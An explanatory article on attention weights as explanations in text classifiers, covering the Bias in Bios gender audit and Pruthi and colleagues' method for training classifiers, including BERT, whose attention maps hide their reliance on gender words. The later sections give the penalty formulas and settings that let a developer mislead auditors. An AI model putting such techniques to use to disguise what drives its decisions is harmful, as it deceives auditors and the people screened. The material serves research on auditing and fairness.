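# Deceptive attention weights in text classifiers that hide reliance on gender words

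## What attention weights are and why they were read as explanations

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories, such as biographies by occupation. Many neural text classifiers contain an attention mechanism, which gives each word an attention weight between 0 and 1 and combines the words in those proportions before the final decision. The weights for a text add up to 1. Anyone with access to them can shade each word by its weight, and since the mid-2010s researchers have offered these displays, called attention maps, as explanations of what a classifier relied on. Such explanations matter most when some words should not affect the decision. For instance, a hiring tool should not treat "she" as evidence that someone is not a surgeon.

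Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained classifiers to tell surgeons from other physicians by their online biographies. They show one biography, which begins "Ms. X practices medicine in Memphis", shaded by the attention weights of two classifiers that both predict "physician". Only the first classifier's map highlights "Ms.". The researchers trained the second with an attention penalty, an extra term that penalizes weight on gender words, but it still used those words. Someone who saw only the second map would probably conclude that "Ms." did not affect the prediction.

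The evidence for this is a comparison of accuracies. More than 80% of the surgeons in the data are men, and the researchers widened the imbalance by keeping only a tenth of the female surgeons and of the male physicians, so gender words help to distinguish surgeons from physicians. Ordinary classifiers of three designs labelled between 96.3% and 97.2% of the test biographies correctly. With the gender words anonymised, the figures fell to between 93.3% and 95.0%. Classifiers trained with the penalty stayed near the higher range, which the researchers believe they could not reach without using the gender words. This shows that the classifiers depend on gender words across some 5,000 test biographies, but not that "Ms." changed the label for this particular physician, who might have received the same one with a neutral title.

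### From word vectors to a prediction

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced attention for translation, and researchers later used the same arithmetic in classifiers. The simplest classifier in the surgeon experiment first looks up a vector for each word, a list of 128 numbers that training adjusts. The vector of the $j$-th word is $h_j$. To score that word, the classifier multiplies $h_j$ number by number with a second trained vector $q$, called the query, and adds up the products.

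$$e_j = q \cdot h_j$$

A score can have any size and either sign. The softmax function converts the scores of a text into positive shares that add up to 1, and these are the attention weights:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(e_j)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}$$

The classifier then multiplies each word's vector by its weight and adds the results, which gives a single vector for the whole text:

$$c = \sum_j \alpha_j h_j$$

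A last layer turns $c$ into a decision. With two classes this comes down to one number $s$, positive for "physician" and negative for "surgeon":

$$s = w \cdot c + b = \sum_j \alpha_j \,(w \cdot h_j) + b$$

Here $w$ is another trained vector and $b$ is a trained constant. The right-hand form splits the decision into one contribution per word. Each contribution is the word's attention weight times $w \cdot h_j$, which one can think of as the word's pull towards "physician".

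Attention designs differ mainly in the scoring step. The occupation classifier in *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), the source of the biographies, passes each vector through a small extra layer before scoring it, but uses the same softmax and weighted sum. Training adjusts all of a model's parameters together to make its predictions more accurate, and ordinary training does not reward attention weights for being informative to a human reader.

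Take the three-word text "Ms. practices medicine", with invented scores and pulls and with $b = 0$:

| Word | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight | Pull towards "physician" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 2 | 1.330 |
| practices | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.000 |
| medicine | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 1 | 0.245 |
| Sum | | 11.107 | 1.000 | | 1.575 |

The sum is positive, so the classifier predicts "physician". In an attention map of the text, "Ms." would be dark, "medicine" paler and "practices" almost white.

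### A large weight and a needed word

Deleting "Ms." from the text makes the softmax divide the full weight between the two remaining words, 0.269 for "practices" and 0.731 for "medicine", and $s$ drops to 0.731. The prediction is still "physician", even though "Ms." had two thirds of the weight.

Changing only the constant $b$, from 0 to −1, reverses the result. The sum is 0.575 with "Ms." and −0.269 without it, so deleting the title now changes the prediction from physician to surgeon. But the attention map stays the same, because $b$ is not used to compute the weights.

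A classifier *relies* on a word if changing or removing the word changes its predictions. Reliance is a property of the whole classifier, and detecting it takes at least two runs, one on the original text and one on an altered text. An attention weight comes from a single run and describes a single step, so it can overstate or understate a word's influence on the prediction. Even a word with a small weight can determine the prediction if its vector favors one class strongly enough.

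To track weights over a whole collection of texts, Pruthi and colleagues list *impermissible tokens*, words that the classifier is not supposed to use. In the surgeon task, these are gender indicators, words that explicitly state a person's gender, such as "he", "her" or "Ms." The *attention mass* is the sum of the attention weights on the impermissible tokens in each text, averaged over the texts and written as a percentage. Gender indicators make up 6.5% of the words in the biographies but had an attention mass of 50.3% in one of the ordinary classifiers, so an auditor who looked at its maps would have had good reason to suspect a problem.

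### Encoders, heads and the CLS token

In most classifiers, an encoder processes the word vectors before the attention step, so each attention weight applies to the encoder's output at a word, not to the word alone. A BiLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network) reads the text once in each direction, keeping a running summary, so the vector it produces at "practices" contains traces of "Ms." and "medicine". Bahdanau and colleagues noted in the original attention paper that each vector holds information about the entire sentence, with a strong focus on the nearby words. Pruthi and colleagues say practitioners often overlook this. An attention map shades the word "practices", but the weight belongs to a vector that may also contain information about the person's gender.

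*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that mixes information between words even more. It learns from a large body of text by guessing hidden words, and a developer can then adapt it to a particular task. The network splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The smaller of its two main versions has 12 layers, and each layer recomputes every token's vector using a weighted sum over all the tokens in the text, so attention happens repeatedly inside the encoder. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which are parallel copies of the mechanism with their own trained numbers, so a single text produces 144 sets of weights.

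For classification, Devlin and colleagues put an artificial token, CLS, at the front of every text. After the last layer, its vector of 768 numbers represents the whole text and is the only input to the layer that predicts the class. The attention weights from CLS to the other tokens therefore seem most relevant to a prediction, but someone still has to choose a head or average over several. This choice can change the result greatly. In the ordinary BERT classifier of the surgeon experiment, the attention mass on gender indicators was 13.9% when averaged over heads and 99.7% when Pruthi and colleagues took the maximum.

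These designs are old for the field, but they are still used alongside large chatbots. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of models for fast decisions, describes BERT-type classifiers as the oldest and most mature family. It puts their response time at 5 to 50 milliseconds, compared with half a second to five seconds for a typical large language model.

### How the weights came to pass for explanations

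Reading attention weights as explanations goes back to machine translation. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that a weight "reflects the importance" of a word's vector for the next step, and they printed the weights as a grid with the English words along one side and the French words along the other. For the phrase "European Economic Area", the bright squares run in reverse order because French puts the noun first. A bilingual reader can check the grid by knowing which French word translates which English one. Text classification has no comparable reference, because nobody knows beforehand which words of a biography a network will use to recognise a surgeon, and an explanation is meant to identify them.

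De-Arteaga and colleagues chose a network with attention because they wanted a fairly simple model that "would be easy to interpret". Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, cite several papers that present attention as making models easy to interpret, and they identify the underlying assumption that the words with high weights are responsible for the output. They rejected this assumption based on their experiments, but Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) disputed that rejection in *Attention is not not Explanation*.

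Part of the difficulty is that "explanation" covers two separate demands. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and *plausible* if it convinces people. They imagine a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in this case, worse even than an obviously poor one, because the judge will act on it.

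An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the type of highlight tells them whether the answer is correct, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model used. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They treat a shaded text as a claim about which words matter, which can be tested by erasing the shaded words and seeing whether the prediction changes. They apply the same standard to models reputed to be interpretable by design, including attention models. Since any explanation simplifies, they would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task than declare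 it faithful or not.

Some researchers still offer attention as an explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists attention weights among feature attribution methods, which score each input word for its importance to a prediction. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), a review, says the weights provide "some interpretability" and lists the difference between attention as a mechanism and attention as an explanation as an open research question.

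*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent system for lawyers that uses attention weights as explanations. Its classifier takes the description of a legal case and predicts which statutes apply. It computes attention over whole sentences, with three heads for each statute, and shows the user the sentence with the largest weight in each head as the explanation. For a section of the Indian Penal Code on theft from buildings, the system picked out a very plausible explanation, a sentence about a complainant who found a storeroom open and the machinery gone.

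Pawar and colleagues mention the debate about attention, and they ran an erasure test. They removed the highlighted sentences and reran the classifier, then ran it on those sentences alone.

| Cases | Predictions tested | Prediction lost without the highlighted sentences | Prediction kept with only those sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian courts | 59,087 | 43.0% | 70.9% |
| European Court of Human Rights | 1,657 | 12.2% | 90.2% |

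Pawar and colleagues conclude that the explanations are of good quality, and the last column gives some support for this, because the highlighted sentences are usually enough to reach the same statute. But in 57% of the Indian predictions and almost 88% of the European ones, the classifier did not need the sentences it had weighted most. They suspect that the long European case descriptions are repetitive, which seems likely and would make any single sentence dispensable. They report no comparison with sentences picked at random, so it is hard to tell how much of the 90.2% comes from the attention weights. This is also a favourable setting for attention, because the system encodes each sentence separately and a sentence's vector contains nothing from its neighbours. In a BiLSTM or BERT, a word's vector also contains information from the words around it.

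### The developer and the auditor

Pruthi and colleagues consider a developer who, unlike these researchers, has a reason to want a particular attention map, because they must use it to justify a classifier to a regulator. The developer controls the training data, the architecture and the loss (the quantity that training reduces), so they can train for both accurate predictions and a map that shows little weight on gender words. They can also guess which words an auditor will check, since the list of English pronouns and titles is short.

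The auditor receives texts, predictions and maps that shade each word by its attention weight. The classifier does compute these weights and use them in its weighted sum, so comparing the maps with the model's internal numbers would reveal no discrepancy. A careful auditor of a BERT classifier might examine each head separately instead of averaging over them, but Pruthi and colleagues anticipated this and wrote a version of the penalty that targets whichever head puts the most weight on the impermissible tokens. An auditor cannot measure the classifier's reliance on gender words from the maps alone. An auditor who can also submit texts can change "Ms." to "Mr." and see whether the prediction changes.

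## An audit that used attention weights to look for gender bias

De-Arteaga and colleagues collected the biographies to audit occupation classifiers for gender bias. They trained the classifiers themselves, in the ordinary way, and then measured how well each one worked for men and for women. Most of their measurements use only the classifiers' predictions. They used attention weights only to find which words reveal a person's gender after pronouns are removed. Pruthi and colleagues quote that step as an example of the practice they criticise.

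The task comes from recruiting. Recruiters browse candidates' websites to find out their current occupations, and a program could do this for them. If the program fails to identify a candidate as a surgeon, she may not appear in a search for surgeons.

### The biographies and the classifiers

The researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. They kept the 28 most frequent occupations and removed duplicates, which left 397,340 English biographies from crawls between 2014 and 2018. These include 118,400 professors but only 1,406 rappers. The median biography has 72 tokens. The researchers inferred each person's gender from the pronouns, so they labeled everyone as either male or female. They say this simplification erases people who fit neither label.

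The researchers removed the opening sentence of each biography, which names the occupation, and had the classifiers predict the occupation from the rest. In their made-up example of Nancy Lee, a registered nurse, the classifier receives only the sentences about her degree from Lehigh University and her experience with weight loss surgery, patient support, education and diabetes. The researchers set aside 99,335 biographies for testing.

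The audit compared three classifiers. The bag-of-words classifier records which words occur in a text, ignoring their order, and learns a coefficient for each pair of word and occupation. The word-vector classifier averages pretrained word vectors and learns coefficients for the average. The attention network passes the same pretrained vectors through a recurrent encoder much like a BiLSTM and combines the outputs using attention weights.

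The researchers trained each classifier once on the complete texts and once on texts without gender indicators. To remove these indicators, which they call scrubbing, they deleted the person's first name and the words "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "mr", "mrs" and "ms". They left in words such as "husband", "mother" and "women".

### The gap in true positive rates

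The true positive rate for an occupation is the share of people in that occupation whom the classifier labels correctly. De-Arteaga and colleagues compute it separately for women and men and subtract:

$$\text{Gap}_{\text{female},\,y} = P(\hat{Y}=y \mid G=\text{female},\, Y=y) - P(\hat{Y}=y \mid G=\text{male},\, Y=y)$$

Here $Y$ is the person's real occupation, $\hat{Y}$ the predicted one and $G$ the gender. A negative gap means the classifier misses women in occupation $y$ more often than it misses men.

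The bag-of-words classifier, trained on complete texts, recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, a gap of −16.5 percentage points. Women make up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. For every 1,000 surgeons, the arithmetic is as follows:

| | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 146 | 854 | 14.6% |
| True positive rate | 54.5% | 71.0% | |
| Correctly recognised | 79.6 | 606.3 | 11.6% |

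A recruiter who relied on this classifier would therefore start from a pool with an even smaller share of women than the profession has. The classifier multiplies the ratio of women to men by 54.5/71, or about 0.77. If the people the classifier found became the next pool and the rates stayed the same, the share of women would drop to about 9% in the second round. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten rounds of this kind with the attention network, letting the gap change with the share of women, and the imbalances grew.

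Surgeons fit a wider pattern. Across the 28 occupations, the bag-of-words classifier's gap has a correlation of 0.85 with the percentage of women in the occupation, so the classifier tends to miss women in mostly male occupations and men in mostly female ones.

But a gap alone isn't enough to identify its cause. Female surgeons might specialise in different fields from male surgeons, or describe their work differently, so a classifier that ignored every pronoun could still miss more of the women.

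### Swapping the gender indicators

To isolate the effect of the gender indicators, the researchers removed first names from the test biographies, swapped the remaining indicators for those of the other gender, and ran the classifiers again. The bag-of-words classifier changed 5.5% of its predictions, the word-vector classifier 12.2% and the attention network 4.6%. Even the lowest figure amounts to more than 4,500 people in the test data.

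Many of the changed predictions follow stereotypes. The classifier labeled some female rappers as models, and some female surgeons as physicians or professors, until the swap gave them male pronouns. It labeled some male paralegals as attorneys until the swap gave them female pronouns.

The test changes two things at once, because the swapped texts reverse the pronouns and also omit the first names found in the originals. De-Arteaga and colleagues report no run in which they only deleted the names, so some of the changes in predictions may come from the missing names rather than the reversed pronouns. They also note that the test shows what a classifier would predict if the same biography used the other gender's pronouns, not what it would predict if the person were of the other gender, since that person might have had a different career and written a different text.

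### What remained after the deletion

Deleting the gender indicators made the gaps smaller and left overall accuracy about the same. For some occupations the gaps remained very large, and they still correlated with the percentage of women.

| Classifier | Predictions changed by the swap | Correlation of gap and share of women, complete texts | Same correlation, indicators deleted | Gender predicted correctly, indicators deleted |
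|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 5.5% | 0.85 | 0.74 | 65.5% |
| Word vectors | 12.2% | 0.86 | 0.71 | not given |
| Attention network | 4.6% | 0.82 | 0.74 | 68.2% |

The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which the researchers trained new classifiers to predict gender from the scrubbed biographies. They used 21 occupations with at least 1,000 training biographies for each gender and drew 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each, so guessing would be right half the time. Without this balancing, the classifiers could have used occupation to predict gender. *TaCo* (2023), a paper on removing gender from text representations, reports that gender can be guessed from occupation alone with at least 62% accuracy on the full dataset. With balanced samples, the 65.5% and 68.2% reflect differences between men's and women's biographies within the same occupation.

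Newer text representations recover at least as much information about gender. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) tested nine of them on synthetic CVs that contain these biographies. The classifiers predicted gender correctly for 74.5% to 80.2% of the scrubbed CVs. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the CVs are balanced by sector but not necessarily by occupation, so some of the accuracy may come from occupation.

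De-Arteaga and colleagues compare scrubbing to the curtain in a blind orchestra audition. Jurors can still hear the candidates' shoes through the curtain, so orchestras also roll out a carpet or ask candidates to take their shoes off. The researchers considered the equivalent step infeasible for biographies, because it would mean deleting every word that correlates with gender, and there are too many.

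### Looking for proxies with attention

A proxy is a word that statistically reveals a person's gender without stating it. "Husband" in a surgeon's biography, for example, usually points to a woman. De-Arteaga and colleagues wanted to know which proxies the attention network used once the pronouns were removed. They justified relying on attention weights with the sentence "The attention weights indicate which tokens are most predictive." Their example is part of Bill Gates's Wikipedia biography, where the network gives "software" and "architect" very large weights and predicts "software engineer".

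They began with the network that predicts gender from scrubbed biographies. For each word in the vocabulary, they added up the attention weights it received across the balanced test set, and they chose the words with the largest totals as candidates. The top five were the same over several training runs: "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female", in that order.

The researchers next compared the two occupation networks, one trained on complete texts and the other on scrubbed texts. For each candidate word and each occupation, they drew histograms of the word's attention weights in both networks. They reasoned that a word whose weights differ greatly between the two is probably standing in for the missing pronouns. "Women" had larger weights in the scrubbed version for all 28 occupations. The weights for "wife" and "husband" were also larger, but by less. The researchers concluded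 that the network seems to use proxies for gender when it has no direct indicators.

This comparison is a sensible way to find suspect words, but it has a weakness because deleting some words raises the softmax weights of the others. Suppose the pronouns in a biography have 40% of the weight and "women" has 6%. If the pronouns are removed and the scores of the other words stay the same, the weight of "women" rises to 10% even though the network has learned nothing new about it. A comparison with neutral words such as "university" would have helped separate this effect from a real change in the network, but De-Arteaga and colleagues do not report one.

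The word "women" can also describe someone's work, since a physician may specialise in women's health and a professor may teach women's history. A large attention weight on the word therefore doesn't show whether the classifier used it as a sign of the person's gender or of the topic of their work.

### The weight on "she"

In an appendix, the researchers compared the attention weights that the two occupation networks gave "she" when processing the complete biographies. The network trained on scrubbed texts gave the word much more weight than the other network did, even though it had never occurred in that network's training data. The softmax effect cannot explain this difference, since both networks processed the same texts.

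De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the result to the ready-made word vectors. These come from a much larger collection of text that does include "she", so the network can treat the word like similar words in its training data. In their account, "she" receives a large weight because it is a stronger gender signal than anything in the training data.

The explanation is plausible, but they tested it only by looking at weights. They do not say how often the scrubbed network changes its prediction when "she" becomes "he". If the prediction changes often, scrubbing only the training data would be risky for an employer whose incoming applications still contain pronouns. If it rarely changes, the large weight is mostly harmless. In either case, an auditor who ranked the two networks by their weight on "she" would call the scrubbed one worse.

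### Which findings need the attention weights

The main results of the audit also hold for the two of its three classifiers that have no attention mechanism. The gaps, their correlation with the share of women, the swap test and the prediction of gender from scrubbed texts all come from counting predictions, so they would still hold even if attention weights meant nothing.

The claim that the occupation network uses "women" and similar words as proxies rests on the attention weights. So does the claim that a classifier can use gender information without producing a gap. The researchers inferred this because the network also gave "women" some weight in occupations with little or no gap. This is surely possible, but a nonzero weight is weak evidence for it, because every word gets a nonzero weight.

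Later work supports part of the proxy analysis with other methods. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, used a simple logistic regression to find words that reveal gender in the same biographies, and "husband" and "women" top their list for women. This confirms that the words carry gender information, but not that an occupation classifier uses them. Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, look for proxies in a CV-scoring model with integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each word changes the output. They then delete the suspected proxies and retrain the model. They describe this approach as more data-driven than the word list of De-Arteaga and colleagues.

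### The biographies in 2025 and 2026

The dataset has stayed in use longer than the classifiers in the audit. A copy of De-Arteaga and colleagues' data on the sharing site Hugging Face contains 396,189 biographies, 53.9% of them about men. Researchers now use it mostly to test methods on data where they know the unwanted signal in advance.

The original audit included a guess that a classifier may use gender to tell apart occupations that are otherwise similar, such as physician and surgeon. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) offer relevant evidence in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, where they paired mostly male with mostly female professions. In their two training sets, 99% and 80% of the people had the typical gender for their profession, and in the test data they reversed the pattern. They also added noise to the labels, which makes a classifier more likely to rely on gender.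 An ordinary classifier got 8.4% of attorneys and paralegals right, far below the 50% expected by chance, but 77.3% of rappers and paralegals. Average accuracy was 28.3% for the five most similar pairs and 58.4% for the five least similar. These results fit the guess and don't depend on attention weights, but Grunenwald and colleagues caution that similarity does not fully explain the differences.

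*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) uses the idea behind the swap test to correct a classifier's predictions. A second model rewrites each text with every value of the unwanted feature, for instance with male and with female names and pronouns, and the method takes a weighted average of the classifier's predictions for these versions. *SAEBench* (2025) uses the biographies of professors and nurses to test tools that split a language model's internal vectors into separate features. It trains a classifier on male professors and female nurses only, removes the features that a tool associates with gender, and checks whether the classifier gets better at telling the professions apart. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) also uses the biographies as a benchmark for erasing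 gender from text representations.

Other researchers measure the gap in true positive rates between men and women in large language models. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports that a Llama 3.1 model named the right occupation for 72.4% of the people in a reduced version of the dataset. The gap was 6.05 overall, but the root mean square of the gaps for individual occupations was 28.50, so most of the disparity is not visible in the overall figure. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) ran 16 open models on 30,000 biographies and instead measured the distance between the occupations predicted for men and those predicted for women. Even a perfect classifier, which would have no gap in true positive rates, would show a difference on this measure, because the men and women in the data have different jobs.

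*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) raises the worry about compounding in a new setting, where a small language model is repeatedly trained on biographies it wrote itself. When the model continued the openings of real biographies, the paper's combined measure of the gaps rose from 13.18 to 20.37 in four rounds, while accuracy stayed near 80%. When it wrote whole biographies from a few examples, the measure rose to 18.82 in two rounds, then fell to 13.45 by the fifth as accuracy dropped to about 72%. The gaps grew less steadily than in the simulation by De-Arteaga and colleagues.

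### Auditing a network whose training is known

This kind of audit can show that a classifier works less well for one gender, but only if the auditor knows the real occupations and genders. A swap test can also show that the listed gender indicators change some predictions. Even if the swap changes few predictions, the classifier may still rely on gender, because the swap doesn't change terms like "husband" and "women's health".

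A network can also show a small gap while still encoding gender. When Orgad and colleagues trained a network on data with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, the correlation between the gap and the share of women dropped from 0.76 to 0.32, but gender remained almost as easy to extract from the network's internal vectors as before. When they retrained only the last layer on the original, unbalanced data, the correlation rose back to 0.70. A good audit result for one classifier therefore may not hold for another that reuses its encoder.

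De-Arteaga and colleagues trained the network themselves, so they knew that nobody had pushed its attention weights away from particular words. Outside auditors often don't know this. Pruthi and colleagues argue that any insight attention weights offer depends on knowing the training objective. An auditor who receives only a finished network and its attention maps cannot tell whether a low weight on "she" came from ordinary training or from a penalty on that word.

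## Training experiments that hide gender words from the attention weights

Pruthi and colleagues hid the gender words by adding a single term to the training loss and leaving the rest of the training unchanged. To copy the method, a developer needs only a list of words to hide and a number that sets how strongly to hide them.

### The attention penalty

For each text, the researchers write a mask $m$, a row of zeros and ones as long as the text. The entry $m_i$ is 1 if the $i$-th word is an impermissible token and 0 if it is not. Multiplying each attention weight by its mask entry and adding the results gives $\alpha \cdot m$, the share of attention on impermissible tokens in that text. Training then minimises $L'$ instead of the usual loss $L$:

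$$L' = L + R, \qquad R = -\lambda \log(1 - \alpha \cdot m)$$

The logarithm is natural. The developer chooses the coefficient $\lambda$, and the experiments used 0, 0.1 and 1. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives ordinary training.

In the simplest classifier of the surgeon experiment, gender indicators had an attention mass of 51.4% after ordinary training and 1.3% after training with $\lambda = 1$. For a single text with those shares, the penalty at $\lambda = 1$ is

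$$-\log(1 - 0.514) \approx 0.72 \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\log(1 - 0.013) \approx 0.013$$

For comparison, the usual classification loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. A loss of 0.72 corresponds to a probability of about 49%. So at $\lambda = 1$, putting half the attention on gender words adds about as much to the loss as giving even odds that the person is a surgeon. At $\lambda = 0.1$, it adds a tenth as much.

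Training changes each adjustable number in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount that depends on the slope of the loss. Write $A$ for $\alpha \cdot m$. By the softmax formula, raising the score $e_j$ of a word changes $A$ at the rate $\alpha_j (m_j - A)$, and $R$ changes $\lambda/(1-A)$ times as fast as $A$. Multiplying the two gives the slope of the penalty for each score:

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial e_j} = \begin{cases} \lambda\, \alpha_j & \text{if word } j \text{ is impermissible} \\[4pt] -\lambda\, \alpha_j \dfrac{A}{1-A} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

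The penalty therefore pushes down the score of every impermissible token by $\lambda$ times its attention weight. Over the whole text these pushes add up to $\lambda A$, which is proportional to the attention that remains on impermissible tokens. When these tokens hold 1.3% of the attention, the total push is about 40 times weaker than when they hold 51.4%. The penalty also pushes up the scores of the other words by the same total amount, mostly those that already have large weights.

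The invented text "Ms. practices medicine" shows the sizes involved. The table applies the pushes once to its scores, with $\lambda = 1$ and "Ms." as the only impermissible token:

| Word | Score | Attention weight | Push | New score | New attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. | 2 | 0.665 | −0.665 | 1.335 | 0.403 |
| practices | 0 | 0.090 | +0.179 | 0.179 | 0.127 |
| medicine | 1 | 0.245 | +0.486 | 1.486 | 0.470 |

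"Medicine" is now the darkest word in the attention map. Real training changes the scores indirectly, by changing the query and the word vectors, which all the texts share.

The classification loss also affects the scores. If the person is a physician, "Ms." helps the classifier in this example, so this loss pushes the word's score up. The size of that push is the product of three numbers: the word's attention weight, the probability that the classifier still gives to the wrong label, and the amount by which the pull of "Ms." exceeds the sum for the text. At the start, the last two are 0.171 and 0.425, and their product is 0.073. Once "Ms." has lost almost all its weight, they are 0.325 and 1.269, and their product is 0.41.

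Both pushes contain the attention weight as a factor, so which one is stronger depends on whether $\lambda$ is larger than this product. A $\lambda$ of 1 is larger throughout, so the weight on "Ms." keeps falling. With a $\lambda$ of 0.1, which is larger only at first, the weight would soon settle, but in the actual experiments 0.1 was usually enough because training can also change the word vectors to make up for the lost weight.

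Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a classifier with a different extra term, which rewards attention weights that differ as much as possible from those of an existing classifier. Pruthi and colleagues instead penalize attention to chosen words. They suggest that a developer who doesn't know which words to hide could choose the few with the largest attention weights in an ordinary classifier.

### Networks with several attention heads

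BERT has 12 attention heads in each layer, so there are several sets of weights to penalise. The researchers tried two versions of the penalty, where $H$ is the set of heads and $\alpha_h$ the weights in head $h$:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = -\frac{\lambda}{|H|} \sum_{h \in H} \log(1 - \alpha_h \cdot m), \qquad R_{\text{max}} = -\lambda \min_{h \in H} \log(1 - \alpha_h \cdot m)$$

The minimum in the second formula picks out the head with the most attention on impermissible tokens. Suppose eleven heads put 1% of their attention on gender words and the twelfth puts 90% there. At $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is 0.20 under the mean version and 2.30 under the maximum version. The total push on the gender words in the twelfth head is 0.9 under the maximum version but a twelfth of that, 0.075, under the mean version. The average share of attention on gender words over all heads is 8.4%, so an auditor would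 need to check each head to find the 90%.

Both versions cover only a small part of the attention in BERT. In *[Re] Reproducing Learning to Deceive With Attention-Based Explanations*, Habacker, Harrison and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiments and learned from the original researchers that the penalty applies only to the weights from the CLS token in the last of the twelve layers. An auditor who mapped the attention in the eleven earlier layers might still have found large weights on gender words.

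Pruthi and colleagues also cut some of the connections between tokens in BERT. In every layer, impermissible tokens could draw only on other impermissible tokens, and the remaining words only on each other. CLS could draw on every token, but no word could draw on CLS. Information from the gender words therefore could not pass into the other words, and could reach the prediction only through CLS.

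### Four classification tasks

The occupation task uses biographies of surgeons and physicians that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected. Habacker's team, which did the replication for a course at the University of Amsterdam, lists the impermissible tokens in the instructions for its code. The list has the same pronouns and titles that De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted in their audit, but no first names.

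The tenfold cut in female surgeons and male physicians made the bias much stronger than in the original data. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in De-Arteaga's test data. If the sample started from a similar share, only about 1.7% of the surgeons left after the cut were women, so "she" almost ruled out "surgeon". The reduced data contain 25,185 biographies, with 17,629 for training, 2,519 for development (comparing versions of a classifier) and 5,037 for testing. These numbers are consistent with a random split made after the cut, which would give the test biographies the same exaggerated imbalance. The cut makes the gain from gender words large enough to measure, but the results therefore do not show how much a classifier would gain from them on a natural mix of doctors.

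For gender identification, the researchers built a toy dataset from Wikipedia biographies. They labelled each text female or male purely by its pronouns and left out texts with no pronouns or with both kinds. For example, a text saying that Jane Austen was educated at home "until she went to boarding school" is labelled female because of "she". The pronouns are the impermissible tokens and make up 7.6% of the words. Because they define the labels, a classifier can use them to label every text correctly, but without them it has to guess from names and other hints.

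The sentiment task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers appended a randomly chosen opening sentence from Wikipedia to each review and declared every word of the review impermissible. The Wikipedia sentence contains no information about the right answer, so a classifier that ignored the review could do no better than chance.

The fourth task is to predict from a recommendation letter whether a large US public university admitted the student to graduate school. Each letter ends with the rank and percentile that the student's mentor assigned. These two entries are impermissible and make up 1.6% of the words.

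The researchers trained three classifiers on each task. The simplest, the embedding classifier, applies attention directly to word vectors. The second runs a BiLSTM before the attention step, and the third is the smaller version of BERT. Habacker and colleagues count 109 million parameters in this version of BERT, compared with between 2.7 and 6.6 million in the embedding and BiLSTM classifiers.

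The researchers saved a version of the classifier, called a checkpoint, after each pass through the training data. They considered only checkpoints whose accuracy on the development texts was within 2% of the ordinary classifier's, picked the one with the largest reduction in attention mass, and ran it on the test texts. They told Habacker and colleagues that conventional training settings were enough, so they had not tuned any. This suggests that a developer could do the same with little skill or patience.

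### Accuracy and attention mass

The table gives each classifier's accuracy on the two gender tasks, with the attention mass in brackets, both in per cent. For the "anonymised" column, the researchers trained the classifiers on texts in which neutral words replaced the gender words.

| Task and classifier | Anonymised | Ordinary | Penalty, λ = 0.1 | Penalty, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, embedding | 93.8 | 96.3 (51.4) | 96.2 (4.6) | 96.2 (1.3) |
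| Occupation, BiLSTM | 93.3 | 96.4 (50.3) | 96.4 (0.08) | 96.7 (<0.01) |
| Occupation, BERT mean | 95.0 | 97.2 (13.9) | 97.2 (0.01) | 97.2 (<0.001) |
| Occupation, BERT maximum | 95.0 | 97.2 (99.7) | 97.1 (<0.001) | 97.4 (<0.001) |
| Gender, embedding | 66.8 | 100 (99.2) | 99.4 (3.4) | 99.2 (0.8) |
| Gender, BiLSTM | 63.3 | 100 (96.8) | 100 (<0.000001) | 100 (<0.000001) |
| Gender, BERT mean | 72.8 | 100 (80.8) | 99.9 (<0.001) | 99.9 (<0.001) |
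| Gender, BERT maximum | 72.8 | 100 (99.7) | 99.9 (<0.001) | 99.8 (<0.0001) |

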